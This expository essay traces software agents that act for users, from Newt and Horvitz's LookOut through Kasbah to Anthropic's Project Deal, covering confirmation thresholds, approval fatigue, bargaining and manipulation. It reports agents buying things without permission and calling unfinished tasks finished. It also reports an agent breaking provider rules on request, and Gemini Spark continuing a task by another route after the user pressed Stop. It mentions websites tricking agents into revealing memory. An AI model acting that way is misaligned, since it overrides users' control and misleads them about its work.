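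The volunteers enjoyed the cartoon agents and found the pictures easy to follow, but the pictures could not show why Newt had chosen an article. One suggestion from the volunteers was that Newt should also show some of the articles it had rejected, with its reasons. In the flight example, if the agent reported that it had rejected the dawn flight because it landed in Providence, the user would learn which guess the agent had made and could correct it.

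When the mail agent explained a suggestion by pointing to similar messages, those messages had determined the suggestion. A language-model agent can explain its choices much more fluently, but it generates the explanation like any other text, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the choice. Its user may therefore feel as confident as Newt's better-informed volunteers without having their knowledge.

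### Horvitz's rule

Maes and Kozierok left users to find good thresholds themselves. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) showed how to calculate them from how good or bad each outcome would be. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, wanted to combine agents with direct manipulation.

His example was LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking. It learned to make these estimates from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and kept learning from what the user did.

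To choose, the agent gives a value, or utility, to each possible outcome. It weights these by the probability, p, that the user wants the service:

expected value of an option = p × (value if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value if the user does not)

The agent takes the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a designer chooses these values on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1:

| Option | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
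|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the probability p is 0.5, acting is worth 0.50, doing nothing 0.60 and asking 0.75, so the agent asks. By the same calculation, it should do nothing when p is below about 0.29, ask when p is between 0.29 and 0.86, and act when p is above 0.86.

The result resembles Maes and Kozierok's pair of thresholds, except that these thresholds change with circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the agent fails to help, so the agent should ask sooner. If the value of wrongly doing nothing falls from 0.4 to 0.1, for example, it should start asking at 20% instead of 29%. Users could change LookOut's default values or set the two thresholds directly, although Horvitz noted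 that setting the thresholds implicitly assumes some set of values.

When a user has explicitly delegated a task, the agent already knows that they want something done. The uncertain part is whether it has the details right. If asking has a fixed value, the agent should act only when:

probability of being right > (value of asking + cost of a mistake) ÷ (value of being right + cost of a mistake)

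The numbers below are invented to compare two tasks:

| | Filing a message | Booking the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts and is right | +1 | +20 |
| Agent acts and is wrong | −2 | −200 |
| Agent asks first | +0.5 | +15 |
| Act only above | 83% | 98% |

To file the message without asking, the agent's confidence should be above (0.5 + 2) ÷ (1 + 2), or about 83%. To book the flight without asking, it should be above (15 + 200) ÷ (20 + 200), or about 98%. At 90% confidence, filing without asking is worth 0.7 on average, compared with 0.5 for asking. Booking without asking is worth −2 on average, compared with 15 for asking. An agent that is 90% confident in both cases should therefore file the message but ask before booking the flight.

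A threshold of 98% is hard to reach because the agent has to guess several details correctly. If it is 95% sure of each of the six missing details, and the details are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. But the agent may not need to ask about all six. If it is 99.5% sure of four details and 80% sure of the other two, the arrival time and the need for a refund, the chance that all six are right is 63%. Once the user answers questions about those two, the chance rises to just over 98%, and the agent can book.

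The agent can also change the task so that a mistake does less harm. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user finish the job. Horvitz preferred an agent that did less but did it correctly to one that made a precise and possibly wrong guess. A travel agent program could present a shortlist, or choose a ticket that the user can cancel for free until the next day. If free cancellation cuts the cost of a mistake from 200 to 20, the threshold for booking drops from 98% to 87.5%.

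Timing also affects the value of a question. Horvitz found that people spent longer on longer messages before they were ready to deal with an appointment, so LookOut learned to wait. If nobody answered its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That is a reasonable response to silence about a calendar. When an agent is booking a flight, the fare may rise before the user answers, but an agent that takes silence as consent might buy the wrong ticket.

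### Where the rule can fail

Someone has to supply the values, and nobody knows exactly how many points a wrong flight costs. The booking threshold changes a good deal with different guesses:

| Assumption | Act only above |
|---|---|
| Original values | 97.7% |
| A mistake costs 50 | 92.9% |
| A mistake costs 1,000 | 99.5% |
| Asking is worth only 5, because the fare may rise | 93.2% |

A single value for "a mistake" also covers very different errors. Booking a middle seat is a nuisance, but booking a flight for the wrong Friday could make the user miss a wedding. Horvitz let users adjust the values, but people who want to save time are unlikely to spend much of it rating how bad each error would be, so most will probably keep the designer's defaults.

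This objection is less serious than it first appears, because any agent that sometimes acts and sometimes asks needs a threshold for choosing between them. The calculation at least shows the assumptions behind a particular threshold. In the booking example, an agent that is 90% sure should ask under every set of values in the table.

The rule also depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. For example, a well-calibrated agent is right 98% of the time when it reports 98% confidence. At that level, just above the threshold, it books without asking and gets 15.6 points on average, only 0.6 more than the 15 it would get by asking. If it is really right only 90% of the time, booking without asking gets −2 on average, 17 points less than asking. Too little confidence does less harm, since an agent that is always right but always asks loses 5 points per booking.

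Checking calibration at this level takes a lot of evidence. An agent that was right only 98% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making 148 bookings without a mistake. No ordinary traveller will make enough bookings to tell the difference. A company with many users could do the test, but its average might hide poor results for people with unusual needs. Maes and Kozierok's confidence score could not be used directly in Horvitz's formula because it was not a probability.

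Asking helps only if the user reads the question. Horvitz considered the burden of bothering people needlessly, but frequent questions can also change how people answer. Someone who approves dozens of requests a day, nearly all of them correct, may start clicking "yes" out of habit, which is called approval fatigue. A more accurate agent can make this worse, because a person who carefully checks 100 requests and finds two mistakes has less reason to keep checking than someone who finds twenty.

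In the booking example, suppose the agent is right 90% of the time and its user reads only one request in five. Asking is worth 15 when the user reads the request, and −2, the same as acting without permission, when the user approves without reading. The average is (0.2 × 15) + (0.8 × −2), or 1.4. This is still better than acting without permission, but most of the protection is gone, and the agent's record will list mistakes that the user apparently approved.

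Maes and Kozierok's agents added a new situation and action to their memory once the user had approved it, so a careless "yes" would have made an agent more likely to repeat the mistake, and with greater confidence.

Users would probably answer with more thought if an agent asked fewer questions, which is a good reason to let it file mail without asking. The wording probably matters too. It is easy to say yes to "Buy this ticket?" without thinking, whereas "This flight lands in Providence and you cannot get a refund. Buy it?" tells the user the two things the agent is most likely to have guessed wrong.

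### Confirmation before a purchase today

Developers of language-model agents have generally required confirmation for every purchase. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early browsing agent, lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the agent's protections and says that some mistakes would be hard to reverse. OpenAI kept this approach for Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained the agent to ask before final actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email.

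This amounts to a "do-it" threshold that no level of confidence can reach. The agent asks before paying however sure it is, which avoids the calibration problem for the payment itself. But it has to be clear which actions require permission. PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent* (2025) quoted OpenAI's promise to seek permission before actions with "real-world consequences" and raised the question of how narrowly the company defined them. Buying a ticket clearly qualifies, but typing a passport number into an airline's form might not feel like a final action, even though the user cannot take it back.

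OpenAI tested how often the agent asked when it should have:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Asked before any relevant action | 91.0% |
| Asked before completing a financial transaction | 100.0% |
| Asked before changing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100.0% |
| Asked before sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% |
| Avoided sharing sensitive data by mistake | 8 of 8 tasks |

OpenAI considered 91% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. If the figure were correct and the failures were independent, an agent that took five relevant actions during a task would ask before all of them only 62% of the time. The perfect score for financial transactions is more reassuring for the flight, but the company did not give the number of trials, so it is hard to estimate how often an agent would miss a confirmation among millions of purchases.

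These tests count the times an agent failed to ask when it should have, so an agent could score 100% by asking about everything. None of the tests measured whether people read what they approved or got the product they wanted. A confirmation before payment helps the user who wants to fly to Boston only if they notice that the ticket is for Providence.

OpenAI added another form of supervision called Watch Mode. When the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive place, such as the user's email or bank account, it stopped if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This makes it harder to approve things absent-mindedly, but it also uses up some of the time that delegation was meant to save. According to PC Gamer, the agent took about an hour to complete a complicated cupcake order. That may be acceptable if the user can do something else meanwhile, but much less so if they have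 to watch.

At launch OpenAI also switched off the agent's access to ChatGPT's memory, so that malicious websites could not trick it into revealing what was stored there. As a result, the agent could not use remembered preferences about airports or luggage. It had to find them in the request or in an account the user had connected, ask the user, or guess.

Google introduced a similar agent, auto browse, in its Chrome browser on 28 January 2026, as Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported. Google's *The new era of browsing* said that auto browse would pause for confirmation before purchases and social media posts, or have the user complete them. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* adds that the user first reviews the agent's plan and checks that it has understood the request. Later the agent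 may hand over the browser for the user to make the payment, accept terms of service or create an account.

Letting the user review the plan early is better than asking a single question at the end. If the plan includes "search flights to Providence", the user can correct it before the agent has filled a basket. The agent also hands the payment over to the user, who finishes the purchase by direct manipulation and has to look at the checkout page. Neither step helps if the plan is too vague to reveal the agent's guesses.

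Google enforces some of these limits more strictly than others. In a passage that 9to5Google quoted, the company said auto browse identifies sensitive banking and medical sites by checking them against a fixed list. But before a purchase or message, the agent "will try to pause". The fixed list does not depend on the model's judgement, though it protects only the sites on it. The agent can fail to pause before a purchase because it has to understand the page to recognise that a button commits the user to buying.

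Google has also added a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which vets each action before it reaches the browser. Unlike a human reviewer, the critic isn't subject to approval fatigue. But it can judge an action only by the information it has about the user's wishes. If the user never said whether Providence was acceptable, the critic has to guess, just as the agent does.

An agent exceeds its authority when it does something that the user or the developer has not permitted. Google lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the mistakes that auto browse can make, along with reporting that an unfinished task is finished, but does not say how often either happens. OpenAI measured a related failure by asking ChatGPT agent to do things that OpenAI's rules prohibited. The agent refused 89% of requests for high-stakes financial actions, such as transfers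 between accounts, while two versions of the earlier Operator had refused 92% and 98%. When the agent complied, it broke OpenAI's rules but did what the user had asked. The results still show that an agent trained to respect a limit may break it, and that a newer agent can do so more often than an older one.

Stopping an agent can also be complicated. Google's Gemini Spark is an assistant that can use auto browse. If a user sees the wrong flight on the screen and presses "Stop" in the browser's side panel, Spark may stop only the browsing and look for another way to continue the task, including a browser on a remote computer. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press "Stop" in Spark's own text box.

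Google tells users that monitoring their tasks is the most important protection, and that they are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. Yet its most expensive subscription allows up to 200 requests a day. If reviewing the agent's plan for each request took only 30 seconds, a person who used the full allowance would spend an hour and forty minutes a day reviewing plans, in addition to any time spent reading the agent's requests for confirmation.

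## Agents that negotiate and buy

When an agent books a flight, the airline has already set the fares. A bargaining agent also has to agree on a price with another party who wants the opposite result. Kasbah, the marketplace that Maes's group introduced in 1996, used an agent on each side of the sale.

Anthony Chavez, a student in the group, built Kasbah to improve on the classified advertisement. Web sites could already help people find ads, but buyers and sellers still had to haggle themselves. Chavez and Maes (1996) hoped agents would save people this work and spare them from talking to strangers. They also thought agents might get better prices than their owners could, because a program can contact more people in less time.

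### How Kasbah's agents bargained

A user who wanted to sell something filled in a form on the Web with:

- a description of the item
- the desired price, which the agent would ask at first
- the reservation price, which for a seller is the lowest acceptable price
- a deadline
- a strategy, which set how the asking price would fall over time

The buyer's form mirrored the seller's. A buying agent started with a low offer and raised it towards the highest price its owner would pay. Owners could change the settings at any time and tell an agent to get their approval before closing a deal. Unlike Newt, the agents did not learn from their owners' past choices. They also used no artificial intelligence.

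The marketplace told each new agent which other agents were trading the same kind of item, and the agents then took turns. On its turn, a selling agent calculated its current price and offered the item to one potential buyer. If the buying agent refused, the selling agent asked what it would pay and recorded the answer. The selling agent approached every potential buyer once before returning to any, and it returned first to the one that had named the highest price.

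Chavez and Maes printed the log of one sale, in which an agent had just under four minutes to sell an ace of spades. Its asking price started at 100 and could drop to 50. The eventual buyer's agent started with an offer of 70 and could go up to 110. The seller's price fell to 96, 91, 87 and 83 while the buyer's offers rose to 81. After 96 seconds the selling agent offered the card at 79, and the buying agent accepted.

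Under its settings, the buying agent would have paid about 83 at that moment. The seller missed the extra 4 because its agent named a price without first asking for the buying agent's. In the version the group used later in 1996, an agent first asked for the other agent's current price and, if that was better than its own, made its offer at that price. The ace would then have sold for 83. But if the buying agent had gone first, it would have asked the same question and paid 79.

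Agents in the later version could send only two kinds of message: a request for another agent's current price, and an offer. An accepted offer was binding on both agents, at least under the marketplace's own rules. Both agents then left the market, so neither could trade the same item twice.

### Three price curves

The strategy determined how an agent moved from its first price to its last. For a selling agent:

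current price = starting price − (starting price − reservation price) × (share of time elapsed)ᵃ

The power a is 1 for a linear curve, 2 for a quadratic one and 3 for a cubic one. With a starting price of 60 and a reservation price of 30, the asking price changes like this:

| Share of time elapsed | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.50 | 58.13 | 59.53 |
| 50% | 45.00 | 52.50 | 56.25 |
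| 75% | 37.50 | 43.13 | 47.34 |
| 90% | 33.00 | 35.70 | 38.13 |
| 100% | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 |

Users saw descriptive names instead of mathematical terms. The linear strategy was called "anxious" and the quadratic one "cool-headed", while the cubic one was called "greedy" for a seller and "frugal" for a buyer.

Two agents can make a deal when their prices meet. If the same seller faces a buyer who starts at 20, will go up to 50 and has the same deadline, the result depends on both strategies:

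| Seller | Buyer | Time elapsed at the deal | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 67% | 40 |
| Cubic | Linear | 81% | 44 |
| Linear | Cubic | 81% | 36 |
| Cubic | Cubic | 87% | 40 |

A patient seller gains 4 from an anxious buyer. A patient buyer and a patient seller agree on the same price as two anxious agents, but later. The patient seller also risks losing the buyer to another seller whose price falls faster.

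An agent's price depended only on its owner's settings and the time, so a selling agent followed the same price curve however many rivals it had.

### Simple agents or smart ones

The first people to try Kasbah were about ten students and one faculty member from Maes's group. For two days they bought and sold virtual playing cards, and the person with the best poker hand won a gift certificate for a local coffee and ice-cream shop.

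Chavez and Maes reported that the players wanted agents that reasoned more like people. Someone selling a house can tell the estate agent that it is taking a long time to sell, and the estate agent works out what to do without being told to switch from a cubic price curve to a linear one. Many players did not even want to choose the desired price. They were also disappointed when an agent accepted the first offer that met its price although a better one was available, a fault that Chavez later corrected.

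In his master's thesis, *Kasbah*, Chavez (1997) interpreted the test differently. He agreed that many players found their agents too simple. But when he asked what would improve the agents, most players wanted more information about the market so they could set prices better themselves. He concluded that people would not trust an agent they could not understand, even if it did its job well.

The group then simplified the agents because early tests suggested that people were uncomfortable letting a complex and unpredictable program buy or sell for them. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues (1997), in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, wrote that user acceptance might limit such agents more than the technology did.

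That is a strong conclusion from early tests on a few people. The estate agent example also suggests that predictability is only one basis for trust. Clients cannot predict everything an estate agent will do, but they can ask for reasons and give new instructions in ordinary words. Kasbah's agents could not hold such a conversation, so a simple curve was the best way to let users understand them.

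### A day of trading

On 30 October 1996 the group tested Kasbah at a Media Lab symposium for people from industry. Chavez and colleagues counted 171 participants, although they put the number at about 200 in their abstract. Many were not technically inclined, and none had heard of Kasbah. Each participant received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. There were nine types of goods, including books, chocolates, mugs, bags, watches and cameras. At the end of the day, participants could buy wine for 70 bits a bottle, which gave the money some value.

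The market was open from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. Participants created their agents at 20 kiosks, where they scanned their name badges to log in and did everything else with a mouse. A visit usually took about five minutes. When an agent made a deal, it paged its owner, who went to a transaction centre to exchange the object for the money.

Around the middle of the day, agents that seemed unlikely to make a deal also sent their owners advice. An agent looking for chocolates might page its owner to say "you may want to raise my maximum offer". In Chavez and colleagues' example, the owner's maximum was 20% below that day's average price.

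The tip could help someone who had misjudged the market. But the average price is what other people paid, and if the chocolates were worth less than that to this owner, the best result was no deal. Following such tips could also push up the average, making more buyers' limits look too low.

Participants created 625 agents, and 510 of them (82%) made a deal. If each deal involved two of those agents, there were about 255 deals. The organisers helped by completing exchanges when one party failed to turn up and by adding their own agents shortly before closing time to distribute the remaining goods.

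The participants also did much of the work themselves. Each changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average, or about 1,100 changes or deletions for 625 agents. Some skipped symposium sessions to follow their agents at the kiosks. The experiment is poor evidence that agents saved participants time, though they evidently enjoyed it.

All these changes make it hard to compare the strategies. Among agents buying mugs, 90% of the anxious ones made a deal, compared with 65% of the frugal ones. But for most other goods, frugal agents succeeded most often, perhaps because impatient owners had raised their prices by hand. Anxious agents paid about 45 for a mug on average and frugal ones about 25, which is consistent with the curves. However, Chavez's thesis gives conflicting accounts of which strategy led to lower prices, so the experiment does not show how well the strategies worked.

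One participant spread a rumour that everyone would get a free watch at the end of the day. Buyers quickly lowered their agents' offers, and the price of watches collapsed until participants learned that the rumour was false. The agents could not check the rumour or respond to it themselves. They negotiated within the limits their owners set, even when those limits were based on false information.

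### Spending the same money twice

Every buying agent kept to its own maximum price, but none took account of what the others had spent, so some participants agreed to buy more than they could afford. A person with 50 bits could create three buying agents, each with a maximum of 40, and end up owing 120.

Chavez and colleagues asked participants why some buyers had been unable to pay. A few had misunderstood how their agents negotiated. Others had expected to pay with money from sales that came too late, and some assumed that they could get credit or that overspending play money would not matter. The transaction centre covered the shortfall. Chavez noted that in a market with real money, the seller could do little except refuse to deal with that buyer again.

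One possible solution is a spending limit that all of a person's agents share, but it is hard to decide when to count money as spent. If the limit covers every offer an agent might still make, someone with 50 bits can run only one agent that can spend up to 40. If it covers only completed deals, two agents may commit the same money at almost the same moment, unless the marketplace checks the balance before each deal.

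Chavez and colleagues also considered linking agents, so that when one bought something, the others stopped. This would suit a person who wanted a mug or a bag but not both. They left this feature out of the experiment because they thought it would take too long to explain.

Kasbah's code kept each agent within its reservation price. A language-model agent's limit may exist only as a written instruction, which the model can misinterpret or fail to follow. A payment system that rejects any purchase above the limit gives better protection.

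Even a strict limit does not ensure that an agent spends money sensibly. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* describes how Anthropic's language model Claude ran a vending kiosk in the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices with a starting balance of $1,000. Claude ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business failed. A bargaining agent could also buy something at a good price that its owner has no use for, although the kiosk was not a test of agents bargaining with each other.

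### Waiting for the deadline

An agent that is predictable to its owner may also be predictable to the people it bargains with. Every Kasbah seller that had not yet made a deal reached its reservation price, the lowest it would accept, at the deadline. A buyer who knew the deadline could therefore wait and pay that price.

Suppose a seller's asking price falls linearly from 60 at 11 a.m. to 30 at 5 p.m. A buyer who offers 50 all day gets the item at 1 p.m., while one who offers 30 gets it at 5 p.m. if nobody else has bought it. The patient buyer can work out the reservation price after the first hour, because the asking price has dropped from 60 to 55 and five more hours at that rate will bring it to 30.

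A patient seller could take advantage of buyers in the same way, because the buyers' offers reached their maximum at the deadline. But if the seller holds out for 50 and the buyer for 30, they will not make a deal.

Waiting is also risky when goods are scarce. If five buyers are waiting for the only mug, four won't get it, perhaps including someone who was willing to pay 50. The tactic works best when there are more sellers than buyers.

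In *Kasbah@MIT*, a thesis on a later version of the system, Smith (1998) thought that buyers were unlikely to exploit this weakness because they did not know a selling agent's deadline, reservation price or strategy, and most would not have seen its first price. This is a good answer when sellers choose their own deadlines, since a price of 55 that is falling by 5 an hour could stop at 45 in two hours or at 30 in five. But in the 1996 experiment every agent had the same deadline, and a display above the market showed the lowest asking price for each type of goods.

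There is little evidence of how often people used the tactic. In the card game, players knew that the agents followed fixed curves and set their prices accordingly. At the symposium, prices generally rose towards the end of the day. Anyone with less than 70 bits could not afford wine and had no use for the money afterwards, so they were willing to spend it on whatever was left.

Chavez and colleagues planned agents that would adjust their prices to the number of competing sellers and interested buyers. These prices would be harder to predict, which would protect the agents' owners from patient opponents. However, the owners would also find the agents' behavior harder to understand, and the group had simplified its existing agents to avoid that problem.

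### The trial at MIT

Both early tests used play money and a small set of standard goods. On 3 February 1998 the group opened Kasbah@MIT to the whole university so that people could trade their own books and music for real money.

These goods were harder to match because a buyer might misspell an author's name. The system therefore treated two descriptions as the same if they were more than 66% alike, so it could confuse "physics" with "psychics". Smith made the agents ask their owners before making a deal, which prevented such mistakes but meant the owners had to keep answering messages.

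Strangers also had to trust each other to hand over the goods and the money. After a deal, each person could rate the other, and users could tell their agents to avoid anyone whose average rating was too low. But someone with a bad rating could open a new account. Smith thought the ratings were good enough for cheap goods but could have "devastating results" with more valuable ones.

The 719 people who joined created many agents, but the agents made few deals. Smith called the results "quantitatively inconclusive". He thought the main problem was that the market had too few items that many people wanted. At the symposium, each type of goods had an average of about 69 agents. At MIT, a better negotiating strategy would not have helped a student sell a particular jazz album if nobody wanted it.

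The system was also slow. The agents took turns on one server, and with several hundred of them a deal could take several minutes. Smith reported that users praised the idea and did not complain about the lack of deals. That is weak evidence of satisfaction, because people who had sold nothing could stop using the site without complaining.

### Bargaining over more than the price

Kasbah's agents could negotiate only over price. Smith pointed out that such an agent would choose the car dealer with the lower price, even if another dealer offered a longer warranty, more features and better financing.

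Negotiating only on price can also miss a deal that would be better for both sides. For example, a shop might sell a used laptop with or without a one-year warranty that is worth $60 to the buyer and costs the shop $20 to provide.

| | Without warranty | With warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Most the buyer would pay | $400 | $460 |
| Least the shop would accept | $350 | $370 |
| Total gain from a deal | $50 | $90 |

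Selling the laptop alone for $375 leaves each side $25 better off, while selling it with the warranty for $415 leaves each side $45 better off. Two agents that can exchange only prices will never find the second deal, and in some cases they will find no deal at all. For example, if the buyer would pay only $340 for the laptop alone, the shop would refuse, but with the warranty the buyer would pay $400 and both sides could gain.

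Robert Guttman and Maes designed Tête-à-Tête for such cases. A shopper's agent could negotiate with shops' agents over price and other terms, such as warranties, delivery times and return policies. MARI, a later system from the group, let buyers and sellers say how much different attributes of a product mattered to them, and used these preferences to match buyers with sellers.

This kind of bargaining requires more from the user, because an agent can trade a higher price for a warranty only if it knows what the warranty is worth to the user. Many players in the card game had not even wanted to choose a price. Disclosing such preferences can also raise the price. A shop that learns that the buyer values the warranty at $60 may charge nearly that much, although the warranty costs only $20 to provide. The agents have to reveal some preferences to find the better deal, but what they reveal can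 affect who gets most of the gain.

Language-model agents can discuss any term of a deal that people can put into words. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, an agent looking for a bicycle offered to include Halloween decorations and paintings in a trade. Two other agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog for free.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes that experiment, which resembled Kasbah but used language models on both sides. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting their owners.

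Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants did not know about this difference. Only one of the markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

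The stronger model did better on most measures:

| Measure | Advantage of Opus over Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |
| Price as a seller | $2.68 higher for the same item |
| Price as a buyer | $2.45 lower for the same item |

The mean price across the four markets was about $20, so the price differences were around 12 or 13%. On these estimates, someone who sold three things and bought three would be about $15 worse off with Haiku than with Opus. Some individual differences were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

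This is fairly good evidence that the choice of model mattered, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared prices for the same items. The price estimates are less certain than the random assignment suggests, because they cover only items that sold, and an agent that was better at finding good opportunities would also seem better at negotiating. The participants were all volunteers from Anthropic, which was testing its own products.

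Most participants do not seem to have noticed the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Satisfaction with the deals was slightly higher for Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. With so few people, a moderate preference for Opus could easily go undetected. People were also comparing different collections of objects, and someone who got a book they wanted might not care about losing a few dollars elsewhere. The fairness ratings have a weakness too, because deals that were unfair in opposite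 directions could average out to 4.

Still, someone might miss the difference, because a person who gets $38 for a broken bicycle does not normally find out that another agent would have got $65. In Kasbah, everyone had the same program, and users could look at the price curves to see what a change of strategy would do. The owner of a language-model agent has no comparable way to see how well it negotiates.

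Giving the agent tougher instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the instructions had no statistically significant effect on selling prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less either. Anthropic noted that this partly conflicts with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's instructions affected how well their agents performed.

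### When some people have better agents

A price advantage transfers money from one person to another, so if a stronger agent sells a lamp for $2.68 more, the buyer pays the extra $2.68. People may therefore pay for better agents just to avoid losing money to those who have them, even if the upgrades leave the group no better off. The two extra deals per Opus user could have created new value, but some may have replaced deals that other people would have made.

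In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn that markets of agents could increase inequality, and that agents may trade at a scale and speed people cannot directly oversee. One remedy they consider is using auctions to allocate resources fairly.

An auction can make skill at haggling less important. In a sealed second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If an item is worth $50 to a buyer, the buyer's agent should bid $50, because a lower bid might lose the item and a higher one might win it at a price above $50. A stronger model could not improve on that bid. This works only if there are several bidders, so it may not suit a market where most items interest at most one person.

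The agent also needs information showing that the item is worth $50 to its owner. In Project Deal, one participant's agent correctly identified his taste but had no information about what he owned, so it bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books. After a five-minute chat, the agent correctly predicted which of two books its user would prefer in 61% of pairs, which Anthropic considered surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Each person had ranked ten books, which makes 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic again found that the choice of model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did, but the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

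## Manipulation and divided loyalty

An agent can know its user's tastes well and still use that knowledge for somebody else's benefit. Suppose a light sleeper asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon. The Harbour is quiet and costs $120 a night. The Plaza is noisier and costs $170, but it has a pool. The Harbour is the better choice for this user, who could still end up at the Plaza in any of these ways:

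| Problem | What happens | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider influences the agent | The Plaza's web page claims an award the hotel never won, and the agent relies on it | The false award, by looking it up |
| The provider steers the agent | The company that runs the agent earns a commission from the Plaza and has the agent list it first | Nothing unusual |
| The agent influences its user | The user picks the Harbour, and the agent replies that travellers like them usually regret it | The pressure, because it is in the conversation |

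The user is most likely to notice the agent's own persuasion because all of it appears on the screen, though people do not always recognise pressure. The user could check the false award, which is on a public page, but the agent was supposed to save them that kind of work. The commission is the hardest to detect because the user sees a decent hotel and a plausible reason for choosing it. To notice the commission's effect, they would have to know what the agent would have recommended without it.

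These problems need different defences. A more sceptical agent might catch the false award, but that scepticism would not protect the user from the agent's own provider. Persuasion is not always wrong. An agent that talks its user out of a hotel next to a building site is helping, and Kasbah's messages suggesting a higher offer were sometimes good advice. A fair test is whether the agent would have given the same advice if nobody else stood to gain from it.

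### Lanier's prediction

In 1995 Lanier predicted that if people saw the world through agents, advertising would turn into "the art of controlling agents". His reasoning amounts to this:

- Advertisers pay to influence whoever chooses what people see and buy.
- Someone who relies on an agent sees mainly what the agent selects.
- An advertisement that the agent ignores is therefore wasted, while one that sways the agent can work even if the user never sees it.

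Advertisers would therefore target the agent, "through bribing, hacking, whatever". Lanier imagined an arms race between armoured agents and advertising agencies full of hackers.

The argument is convincing about incentives, but how strong it is depends on how much people delegate. If the agent only draws up a shortlist, the Plaza can still persuade the user with a photograph of the pool. The argument also assumes that advertising can sway an agent. If agents responded only to real price and quality, the best way for a hotel to influence them would be to offer a better room for less money, and Lanier's arms race would benefit travellers.

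### Whom the agent serves

In *Agents and Angels*, a chapter of *The Social Life of Information*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accepted that software agents were already useful for finding information, suggesting products and comparing prices, but thought that negotiating on a person's behalf would be much harder for them. John Seely Brown was chief scientist at Xerox, and he and Paul Duguid described themselves as great admirers of agents. They thought brokering and negotiating involved more than processing information, because both were social acts in which people adjust to one another and often change their minds about what they want.

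One example came from the anthropologist Jean Lave, who studied people in supermarkets. The shoppers set out with lists and came back talking about best buys and lowest prices, but in the shop they had kept changing their goals and preferences. An agent that followed the original list would have bought things its user no longer wanted. When people negotiate, they also give up demands to preserve a relationship, even when they are in the right. Bots did not do this, and in experiments at IBM and MIT they started price wars and drove human suppliers out of the market.

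Brown and Duguid also argued that users often could not tell whom an agent served. They gave three cases:

- Amazon recommended books much as the staff of a bookshop might, until it emerged that publishers had paid for some of the endorsements. Amazon promised to mark these in future.
- American Airlines ran a booking system that was supposed to show all available flights but gave extra weight to the airline's own.
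- Amazon offered to find the cheapest copy of an out-of-print book, and customers complained that it often recommended a dearer one.

In the last case, they asked whether the agent was inept or corrupt, and whether the user could tell the difference. A traveller who ends up at the Plaza may not be able to tell either, because an honest mistake and a hidden commission can lead to the same booking.

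The point about social acts applies less to a hotel booking than to a long business relationship. Someone who will visit Lisbon once has little goodwill to protect, and a language-model agent can ask whether its user's plans have changed. It has become harder since 2000 to tell whom an agent serves. An investigator could in principle find the extra weight in an airline's program, but no single line of code makes a language model favor the Plaza.

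### The case for agents

Defenders of agents can reply that people are poor shoppers too. A person may look at ten hotels, get tired and take the one at the top of the page. Rushkoff (1998), in *Will Software Agents Rob Us Of Our Identities*, reported the promoters' promise that a shopping agent would find the best price anywhere online, though he distrusted the hype. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, accepted that agents can look through more products than people do.

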